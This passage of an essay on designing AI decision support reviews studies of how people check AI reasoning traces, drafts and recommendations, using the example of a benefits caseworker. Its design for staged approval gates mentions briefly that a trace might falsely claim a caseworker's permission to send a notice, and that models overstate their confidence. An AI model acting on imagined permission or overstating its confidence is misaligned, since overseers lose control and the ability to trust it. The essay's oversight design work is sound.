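A wrong verdict led people to report more errors of every kind, but it also raised reports of errors in sound reasoning by 23 points. With these false alarms subtracted, detection of missing steps was 27 points with a right verdict and 21 with a wrong one, and detection of contradictions was 51 and 55. A wrong verdict seems to have made readers more suspicious without making them much better at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Some of the false alarms are defensible, though, since reasoning that ends in a wrong verdict has arguably gone wrong somewhere.

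The caseworker is less likely to object to anything in the trace if recovering the money looks right to her. But if she half remembers a phone call that makes recovery look wrong, she may object to the payroll figures even though they are correct.

Tone also affected how often readers reported errors. Park and colleagues reworded the reasoning to sound either confident, with phrases such as "it is evident that", or hedged, with words such as "might" and "perhaps". Readers reported errors in 40.5% of the confident texts and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. A trace summary that replaces a model's hedges with confident wording could therefore make errors harder to notice.

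Moral judgements are an imperfect test, because readers may think a missing step is too obvious to write down. The rules on overpayments give the caseworker a clearer standard for what a complete argument must include, so she may do better than these figures.

### How often people check in ordinary use

Some experienced users read traces even when they aren't taking part in an experiment on errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they review traces sometimes or often. The sample is too small and selective to show much about other users, and people's reports may differ from what they do.

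In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of these replies questioned the answer.

Users questioned the AI's answers in two ways, which the study calls checking and challenging. A user who writes "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" is checking, while one who writes that the official notice gives a different date is challenging. The other users carried on with the answer.

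Questioning varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. That tenth made up 14.0% of the conversations about technical problems and 5.2% of those about writing. Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% for users who had just accepted one. Most of that difference comes from conversations in which users challenged answers throughout.

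Visible reasoning had no consistent relationship with how often people questioned the AI's answers. In one of the two collections, people checked and challenged answers more often when they came with a reasoning trace. In the other, people challenged such answers less often and checked them about as often. The collections differ in their users, models and file formats, so the study can't isolate the effect of the trace.

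Users often had few sources to check an answer against. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, though this figure is probably too high because the automatic detector made mistakes. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. A user who doubts an unsourced answer can ask the assistant about it, but the reply is an after-the-fact explanation from the same system.

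A transcript doesn't show whether somebody opened a source, searched the web or phoned a colleague, so a person who did all of this and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted the answer. The study leaves out answers that got no reply, so it misses anyone who stopped chatting to look something up. It also doesn't establish whether the users' objections were correct. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many cases it missed. The 28.7% therefore measures visible objections, and the rate of successful checks could be higher or lower.

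### When checking is feasible

A reader can realistically catch a mistake in a trace if she has the skill to recognise it, the mistake shows in the text, and checking takes less effort than doing the task herself.

Finding a mistake in the reasoning often takes local knowledge. The caseworker will doubt the step from "no report on file" to "no report" only if she knows that phone calls don't always reach the file, and someone in her first week may not know that. AI tools can make this problem worse by letting more people produce work they can't assess. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a survey of 162 people who build software with AI help, in which Fawzy and colleagues argue that wider access to building software doesn't bring equally wide access to the expertise needed to evaluate it.

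Some mistakes in a trace are easier to spot from the text than others. The caseworker could catch a wrong multiplication by reading the trace alone, but she would need the payroll extract to catch a wrong month for the wage rise. She could not learn about the March call from either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving it requires outside information suited to the subject. More reasoning from the same file would therefore not have helped her much.

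The time needed to check a trace depends on its length as well as its difficulty. A trace of 20,000 tokens takes about an hour to read. If the caseworker can work through the claim from the file in 20 minutes, it makes no sense to check it by reading the trace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking what an explanation lets a reviewer check that was previously unavailable or too much work to check. By that standard, a link to the payroll entry is useful, but three more paragraphs of argument are not. Even ordinary checking takes a lot of time. In an earlier study of programmers, which *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* also cites, participants spent an average of 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying the AI's suggestions.

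Help that makes checking faster can also make it less accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people verified AI-generated answers against a source document with different kinds of help. AI explanations and passages retrieved from the document both saved time, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though using the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones. The passages help because the reader compares the answer with text the AI didn't write.

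An office could also divide the review into small questions, such as whether each figure matches its record. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says this can make each check easier but introduces new sources of error. For example, the July trace would pass every question about its figures and still lead to the wrong notice.

Another model can do part of the search for missing steps. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether a text contained an error, the same question they had put to people, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they also described the three kinds of fault, it caught 79%, and false alarms on sound texts stayed at 20%. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. Such a checker could flag that the claimant might have reported his wages in some way that the file doesn't include, which might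 be enough to remind the caseworker of the call. With the most sensitive instructions, though, she would also get warnings on half of her sound cases, and might soon stop reading the warnings.

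## Ways of presenting reasoning that leave the judgement to the reader

The office can't rely on the caseworker to spot every gap in a trace, but it can change what her screen shows. It can ask for her view first, hold the reasoning back, add counterarguments, link claims to records, state what is uncertain, or leave out the recommendation. Most of these changes take some of her time, and the evidence for them is uneven.

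### Asking for the person's own judgement first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to stop themselves settling on the first diagnosis that fits. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three similar interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, on people receiving AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave them suggestions with explanations. In the ordinary designs, these appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

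When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. Participants answered 49% of these questions correctly without any AI, 27% in the forcing designs, and 8% when the suggestion appeared immediately, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They made no difference to overall accuracy across all questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably from each other, so the experiment isn't evidence that judging first works better than waiting. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions.

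A first judgement gives the caseworker something of her own to compare with the advice. The assistant's reasoning can still sway her, as it did participants in the hiring experiment, who also judged first. Her judgement also depends on what she remembers at the time. If she writes "overpaid, recover the money" without thinking of the March call, she has made the same mistake as the assistant, and seeing it agree will probably make her more confident.

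Asking the reader a specific question might help her remember relevant details. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for workplace writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered what-if questions, although participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

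The results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the assumption questions were the most effective way to reduce overreliance. The difference between asking about assumptions and asking nothing wasn't statistically significant. One analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Asking both kinds of question had no clear advantage over asking one.

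A language model can also respond to the person's reasoning instead of presenting its own. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people put together an investment portfolio with two assistants. One recommended funds, while the other asked them to write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted comments into their text in bold. People built slightly better portfolios with the commenting assistant, though 21 people are too few to establish a small improvement. It also fitted their own thinking better, but the recommending assistant gave them more new ideas for less mental effort. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. If the caseworker wrote that she thought the claimant had phoned, a commenting assistant could reply that the file contains no record of a call and that the call log would show whether there was one.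 But it could only do this if she mentioned the call.

### Showing the reasoning on request or after a delay

In the meal experiment, the button and the 30-second wait held back both the AI's suggestion and its explanation. A milder version, used in the Claude app, shows the answer and collapses only the reasoning. Readers who expand the reasoning have seen the answer first, so they may already be anchored to it.

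Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested this milder version with 68 people. Each person asked an AI six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and accepted or rejected its answers. The reasoning appeared with the answer for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and behind a button for 23. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning contained an error and whether it ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

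| What the researchers varied | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Timing of the reasoning | 89% at once, 95% after a delay, 88% on request |
| Correctness of the reasoning | 94% correct, 86% with an error |
| Closing sentence | 96% confident, 91% none, 84% doubtful |

Correctness and expressed certainty had statistically significant effects, but timing did not. The comparison of timings was much less sensitive, because it was between small groups, while each participant saw every combination of correctness and certainty. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level), the smallest difference that two groups can reliably reveal is roughly:

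d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group and s measures how much individuals differ in how often they accept answers. With 23 people per group and the paper's average s of about 0.16, d is about 13 percentage points. Acceptance was already 89% when the reasoning appeared at once, so it could not have risen by that much. Detecting a difference of four points, roughly what seeing the reasoning added in the hiring experiment, would have required about 240 people per group. The result rules out a very large effect of timing, but not the moderate effects that an office might care about.

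The experiment also seems to have tested something other than overreliance. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, both when its reasoning is sound and when it places the city in California. Rejecting that answer because of the bad reasoning would be an understandable mistake.

A delay takes time on every case, including those where the caseworker has no doubts. Thirty seconds on each of 100 notices adds up to 50 minutes. A button takes almost no time, but some people won't press it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports an experiment on estimating incomes that put the evidence for and against behind two buttons. Only 57 of 91 participants opened the evidence in every round. If only a folded panel mentions the missing report, a caseworker who sees no reason to open it won't find out what the assistant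 lacked.

### Giving arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people judge AI answers they can't check themselves. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve such problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

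The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full trace, and the third saw a trace summary. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued afterwards that the answer was right. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

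The paper reports precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (R), the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures determine how often people accepted wrong ones. Out of 100 right answers they accepted 100 × R, and P fixes how many wrong answers they accepted along with those:

share of wrong answers accepted = R × (1 − P) / P

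For the full trace this is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 0.55.

| What people saw | Precision | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Answer and full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Answer and trace summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% |

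In the table, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about two. Another table in the paper reports acceptance of wrong answers directly and shows no rise (54.2% with the answer only and 54.0% with the trace). The trace therefore helped people somewhat in this experiment. The abstract's claim that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness" is too strong for the trace. It fits the one-sided explanation better, though even that raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

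Only the two-sided explanation clearly lowered the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, but the groups were small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between the trace and the two-sided explanation is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. In the paper's main statistical model, people accepted wrong answers significantly more often with one-sided than with two-sided explanations, and they were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone. Simpler comparisons in the appendix couldn't rule out that there was no difference in either case.

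Two-sided explanations also make people doubt right answers. Participants were equally accurate overall with the trace and with the two-sided explanation (60.4%), but only because the AI was right half the time. If an assistant were right in 90 of 100 cases and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates the paper reports directly, the two-sided explanation would prevent 0.7 wrong acceptances (10 × 0.071) and cause 6.6 wrong rejections (90 × 0.073) compared with the trace. The two-sided explanation would be worthwhile only if the office considered a wrongful demand for money at least about nine times as bad as an unnecessary objection. It might well, since an objection may only mean that the caseworker spends ten minutes checking a record.

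How much this helps the reader depends largely on the quality of the objections. A model that must argue against every answer has to write something even when the answer is right. In the paper's example, about a correctly solved integral, the case against the answer consists mostly of mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a warning that payroll data may contain errors, which is always true but rarely useful. "The claimant may have reported the change by phone, and the assistant did not search the call log" is a much better objection, because the reader can check it.

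Perceived helpfulness is a poor guide to an explanation's value. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation and 57% for the real trace. But the one-sided explanation came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer.

### Linking each claim to its source

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking the AI against the likely benefit. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

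According to Stanford HAI's account of the studies, written turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce overreliance in mazes of any difficulty, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. A coloured line that visibly ran into a wall reduced it, especially in the hardest mazes. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned more money for a correct answer.

A caseworker has to follow a long reasoning trace step by step. A link that opens the payroll file at the March entry, with the figure highlighted, lets her see at a glance whether the claim and the record agree. If the link opened the whole 40-page file instead, she would have to find the figure herself.

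Easy access also affects whether people look at the evidence. In an experiment in Sun's doctoral thesis, people judged claims with the help of an AI's prediction and explanation, and could open the source documents on the same screen. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. When they used the documents, they relied less on the AI's advice and felt more confident in their decisions. However, they chose when to open a document, so they may have done so because they already doubted the advice.

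Links work badly for a claim that something didn't happen. According to the July trace, the claimant failed to report the change, and the natural source for this is a search of the file that returned no results. If that search appeared as a footnote beside two sound payroll references, it would look like a third piece of proof. The screen should instead mark the claim visibly with a label such as "no record confirms this". Software can check that a linked entry exists and contains the quoted figure, but deciding whether the entry supports the claim takes more judgement, and a model that does this can make mistakes too.

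### Stating uncertainty and missing information

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding a single sentence of confidence or doubt changed acceptance by 12 points. The researchers added these sentences to both sound and faulty reasoning, so people were influenced by wording that gave no information about whether the answer was right. An assistant that always sounds sure will therefore get more agreement than its reasoning justifies, and one that always hedges will make people reject good advice.

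A stated level of confidence is useful only if it matches how often the assistant is right. Xiong and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge. An office can test this on past cases. If the assistant was right in 70 of the 100 cases where it stated 90% confidence, the screen should show 70% or leave the figure out.

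Even an accurate figure wouldn't help much with the July case. "90% sure" describes the assistant's record over many cases, and the caseworker can't tell from it whether this claimant is one of the other 10%. If the assistant writes "Call log not searched", she knows what to check. None of the experiments described here tested a statement of this kind, so the argument for it is indirect. Readers often overlook a missing step, as in the study of moral judgements, and if the gap is stated they don't have to notice it themselves.

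The assistant can't list all the information it lacks. Reicherts and colleagues use Holstein and colleagues' term "unobservables" for factors that affect a decision but lie outside the system's data, such as a complicated family background in a social-care case. The software can reliably compare the sources the assistant searched with a fixed list of places where reports arrive, such as the call log, the post and the front desk. The resulting list of unsearched places will be nearly the same for every case, and staff may stop noticing it after a few weeks. Showing only the sources that could change the recommendation would slow that down.

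### Offering evidence without a recommendation

The most radical option is to leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never recommends anything. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. He argues that decision support is usually built like Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

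A tool in this style would show the caseworker several possible explanations of the payroll figures: the claimant reported nothing, he made a report that the office lost, or the payroll data are wrong. Under each, it would list the evidence in the records for and against it. It would not make a recommendation. Miller recommends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions when they are infrequent enough to leave time to explore the options and a person is accountable for the outcome. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose having several models debate the possibilities, but this is a position paper without an experiment.

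Tests of the basic idea have been disappointing so far. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. A simple statistical model supplied the advice, and GPT-4o put the evidence into words. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

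| Help | Average error | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in error weren't statistically significant, but every group with evidence took longer than the group with only a recommendation. The statistical model wasn't much better than the participants, so there was little room for any help to improve their estimates. Kornowicz also describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, in which evidence without a recommendation improved estimates of house prices without taking people longer. That experiment showed some evidence by default, whereas in Kornowicz's version of Miller's approach people had to ask for it.

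Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy scores can miss. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with no AI, with a recommendation, and with evidence alone. What changed was how much evidence people needed before saying yes. Signal detection theory measures this threshold as:

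c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts themes on weaker evidence. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Showing only the evidence lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

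Suppose a caseworker approves 80% of justified demands and 20% of unjustified ones, so that c is zero. If c fell by 0.34 and she remained equally good at telling the cases apart, she would approve about 88% of justified demands and 31% of unjustified ones. The office would recover more of its money, but about 50% more claimants would receive a demand they shouldn't have.

A lower threshold isn't always worse. Benk and Miller's participants were very cautious to begin with, so becoming less cautious may have done them no harm. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public who differed in how well they knew this kind of puzzle, so the finding is weak evidence about professionals. The clearer drawback of leaving out the recommendation is that decisions took longer, at 48.5 seconds each with evidence alone compared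 with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.

### A screen for the caseworker

The design below combines several of these measures for the July case. The caseworker sees the first three parts together and the rest after she has answered the question.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | Wages rose in March (link to payroll entry). Benefit unchanged from March to June (link to benefit file). Difference: $640 (link to calculation) |
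| Gaps | Searched: payroll, benefit file. Not searched: call log, post, front-desk notes |
| Question | "Could the claimant have told us about this in a way the file doesn't show? What do you think should happen?" |
| Recommendation | Recover $640 |
| For | The payroll and benefit figures show an overpayment. The file contains no report of the change |
| Against | He may have reported it by phone, by post or in person. No record confirms that he failed to report |
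| Behind a button | Trace summary |

The facts come first because they are the quickest part to check, and each link opens the exact entry. The caseworker needs them to form her own view. They don't include the claim that he failed to report, because no record supports it.

The list of gaps comes from the software's search log, so it doesn't depend on what the model's answer includes. It stays visible because some people never open a panel. The office should also reconsider whether the assistant should be able to search the call log, since a search would help more than any warning.

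The question is about contact with the claimant because a general "are you sure?" would be unlikely to remind her of a call four months earlier. It comes before the recommendation so that the recommendation doesn't influence her answer. There is only one prompt because Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining two kinds, and each prompt takes time. If she remembers the call, she can look it up before reading any argument for recovery.

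Whether to keep the recommendation is less clear-cut. Leaving it out might keep her threshold more consistent, but it would slow her down, and neither Kornowicz nor Benk and Miller found that leaving it out made people more accurate. Recommendations alone did help the screeners in the MIT Solve competition. For a rare and serious case, such as suspected fraud, the office could omit the recommendation and show only the evidence for each possibility.

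Arguments for and against get equal space, but the assistant may include only objections that the caseworker can look up. If it finds none, the screen should show that instead of filling the space. The screen omits the assistant's stated confidence because the office hasn't yet compared it with the assistant's results.

The trace summary stays behind a button mainly to save the caseworker reading time. The evidence on when to show reasoning is too weak to show that a button protects her judgement, and the full trace in Palod and colleagues' experiment helped people recognise right answers. She should be able to find out how the assistant got from the figures to its recommendation if she wants to.

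No experiment described here tested this combination, so the office should try it on old cases where it knows the right outcome. It should include enough cases in which the assistant was wrong, and count separately how often staff accept right and wrong recommendations. It should also time the staff, because a screen that adds two minutes to each case may be worth using for a demand for $640 but not for a change of address.

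## Separating recommendation, preparation and commitment

A well-designed screen helps the caseworker less if the assistant has already prepared a finished notice, because she then decides whether to stop the notice when she should be deciding what to do. An office can avoid this by building the assistant as a sequence of three states: recommendation, preparation and commitment. In each state the model has only the tools it needs, and the software moves to the next state only when a person chooses to proceed.

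### What the assistant can do at each stage

The table shows how this could work in the benefits office.

| | Recommendation | Preparation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | The question, the payroll data and the benefit file | The action the caseworker chose and the facts she confirmed | The one draft she accepted |
| What the assistant may produce | An analysis, a recommendation and a list of gaps | Drafts, calculations and filled-in forms | Nothing |
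| Tools and permissions | Can read records but can't write anything | Can read records and save to a drafts folder | None; separate software sends the notice |
| What the software logs | Sources searched, the advice, her own judgement | The action she chose, each draft, her edits | Who confirmed which text and when, and whether it went out |
| What she does to move on | Chooses an action to prepare | Accepts a draft as ready | Confirms that the office should send it |

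Permissions protect the claimant better than instructions do. If the office only tells the model not to send anything without approval, the claimant's protection depends on the model following that instruction every time. A model with no sending tool can't send the notice, whatever it concludes in its trace. The office should also check that saving a notice to the drafts folder changes nothing for the claimant.

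The model produces nothing at the commitment stage, so it can't reword the notice after the caseworker has read it. She approves the notice for sending at an approval gate, a point where the system stops until an authorised person confirms a specific action.

### The rules for moving on and going back

When the caseworker agrees with an analysis, the software should still ask her what to prepare before it drafts anything. She can accept that the office overpaid $640 without having decided to ask for it back. She might prefer to recover part of the money, ask the claimant what happened, or do nothing until she knows more. If the software treated "yes, the figures are right" as a request for a recovery notice, it would make that choice for her.

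Accepting a draft does not authorise sending it. When a user accepts a drafted notice, she confirms that the text says what she wants. Whether to send it today can depend on other things, such as whether a supervisor has to sign it or whether the claimant has an appointment tomorrow. Likewise, if she types "send it when it's done" before the notice exists, she can't have approved its contents, so the software should treat her message as a request for a draft.

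Text in a trace never counts as permission. A trace might contain the sentence "the caseworker has confirmed, so I can send the notice" because the model misread a casual remark or copied the idea from a letter in the file. Permission has to be an event that the software records outside the model, such as a logged-in person clicking the button for one specific action. Auditors can still search traces for claims of permission, since these may reveal that the assistant regularly misreads what people say.

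The caseworker also needs to be able to return a case to an earlier stage. If she changes only the wording of a draft, the case can stay in preparation. If she adds a new fact, or changes the sum or the grounds, the software should cancel the draft and return the case to the recommendation stage, because the analysis behind the draft no longer holds. Going back should take one click and need nobody else's consent, because otherwise going forward will always be easier.

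### The July case, stage by stage

In this version of the case, the caseworker doesn't remember the phone call at first.

1. Recommendation: the assistant reads the payroll data and the benefit file, advises recovering $640, and lists the call log as not searched. The caseworker checks the figures and agrees that the office overpaid him. The software asks what she wants to prepare.
2. Preparation: she chooses full recovery. The assistant drafts a notice that includes the sentence "You did not tell us that your wages had changed."
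3. Rejection: she reads that sentence, pictures the claimant opening the letter, and remembers that he phoned in the spring. She rejects the draft and gives the call as her reason. The software cancels the draft and returns the case to the recommendation stage.
4. Recommendation again: she finds the call of 11 March in the log and adds it to the file. The assistant now advises correcting future payments, and points out that a report made on time can affect whether he has to repay. She reads the rule and decides not to recover the money.
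5. Preparation again: the assistant drafts a letter that gives the new rate of benefit and tells the claimant that he owes nothing for March to June. She shortens it and accepts it.
6. Commitment: she confirms the letter at the approval gate, and the software sends it.

The stages gave the caseworker another chance to remember the call but didn't guarantee that she would. The draft seems to have helped, since a sentence addressed to a real person is more concrete than a line about an empty field. If she had skimmed the notice, it would have gone out with the mistake.

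### How a draft can settle the decision

Many assistants attach a finished draft to their recommendation, as this one did when it first advised recovery. The caseworker then sees the advice and the letter together, and the draft can settle questions she hasn't considered. The letter needs a sum, a deadline and a method of payment, so the assistant fills them in. If it demands the whole $640 within 30 days, those terms stand unless she thinks of changing them. Once she has spent ten minutes improving the wording, starting again means throwing away her own work. If she would rather ask the claimant what happened, she has to think of that option herself and write the letter from scratch, because the assistant hasn't drafted one.

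Research on doctors shows some of this happening with AI drafts of replies to patients, which many hospitals have tried. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with nine eye surgeons in India and 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote a reply from scratch, one could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, and one could tell the model what to change. The doctors who could edit the drafts directly left 110 of the 144 (76%) unchanged, and those who gave instructions left 93 (65%) unchanged. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before taking a "head bath", but he kept a draft that gave one week because it was "not completely wrong".

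The time measurements help to explain this. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and editing a draft took 50 seconds when the doctor changed anything. The paper gives an average of 27.9 seconds for all drafts in the direct-editing group, which implies the time for those that doctors left alone:

(144 × 27.9 − 34 × 50.2) / 110 ≈ 21 seconds

Nearly all the time saved therefore came from drafts that nobody changed. A doctor with a full inbox has a strong incentive to judge a draft acceptable. When doctors edited drafts directly, they mostly shortened the text, and they added new content to only 14 answers. The caseworker's phone call would be an addition of this kind.

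But leaving a draft alone was often the right choice. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The researchers didn't plant errors, but some occurred naturally. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and a doctor corrected it. The paper doesn't report how many of the 110 unedited drafts contained a mistake, which would best measure overreliance.

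An older simulation suggests that a draft can change the advice as well as the wording. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six cancer doctors reply to 100 invented patient messages, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were very close in content to the drafts and clearly different from the doctors' own replies. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, and more likely to explain how patients could look after themselves.

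Doctors also agreed with each other more when they worked from drafts. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Hospitals may welcome that consistency, but doctors who start from the same draft can also share its mistakes. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), doctors judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, usually because it was wrong about how urgent the problem was. The experiment dates from 2023, so current models probably write better drafts. The paper doesn't report what share of drafts doctors left unedited.

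### Drafts in everyday use

In real clinics, doctors seem to rely on drafted replies less than these simulations suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did almost always had to edit them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in the Netherlands sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft for 58% of the messages and from a blank reply for the rest. Only about a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

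Clinicians also seem to reject the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones. Incomplete answers and details from the wrong patient's record were less common among the used drafts. A few omissions were slightly more common, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care. That difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so it could be chance, though it fits the earlier evidence that readers miss what a text leaves out.

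Doctors change less when the draft is a note for the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that software had written after listening to appointments. Among 960 notes with data on editing, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 (14.9%) untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a doctor's habits may matter as much as the quality of the draft.

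An office can't tell from these rates whether its staff are careful. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a reviewer may change little because the draft is accurate or because she hardly looked at it. Changes aren't always improvements, either. In a study the paper cites, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between an AI and the people extracting the same data from hospital records.

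A draft can also help people notice details. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners wrote descriptions of videos for people who can't see them. Eight participants reported that the drafts drew their attention to details they might have missed, while another preferred to watch without one to avoid "bias for observation". Both effects are plausible in the benefits office, which is a reason to time drafts carefully rather than ban them.

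### Preparing more than one option

The simplest remedy is to draft nothing until the caseworker has chosen an action. A model can write a letter in seconds, so she loses little by waiting for it. If she needs to see what each action would involve before choosing, the assistant can prepare several to the same standard.

| Option | What the assistant prepares |
|---|---|
| Recover the money | A notice, with the sum and the repayment terms left blank |
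| Ask the claimant first | A short letter asking whether and how he reported the change |
| Correct future payments only | A letter giving the new rate, and a file entry explaining why the office won't recover the $640 |
| Do nothing yet | A file entry with the reason and a date for looking at the case again |

The option of doing nothing also needs a draft, or it would be the only one the caseworker has to write herself. That draft should include the cost of waiting, which is another $160 for each month the benefit stays too high. The recovery notice leaves the terms blank, so she has to decide them herself. This takes her a minute longer than accepting a suggested figure would.

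None of the studies described here tested this arrangement. Four drafts take longer to read than one, and the assistant still decides which options to include. A strong draft beside three weak ones would push the caseworker towards the strong one. Staff should therefore be able to ask for an option that isn't on the list, and the office should check whether the favoured option always comes first.

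Sharma and colleagues suggest other safeguards, including regular audits and a rule that doctors must justify their edits. The audits seem sensible, but the rule would make disagreeing with a draft slower than accepting it.

### Where people want an assistant to stop

People seem to distinguish between an assistant that advises them and one that acts for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The advisors differed in whether they recommended the option the participant's values favoured and whether they argued from those values.

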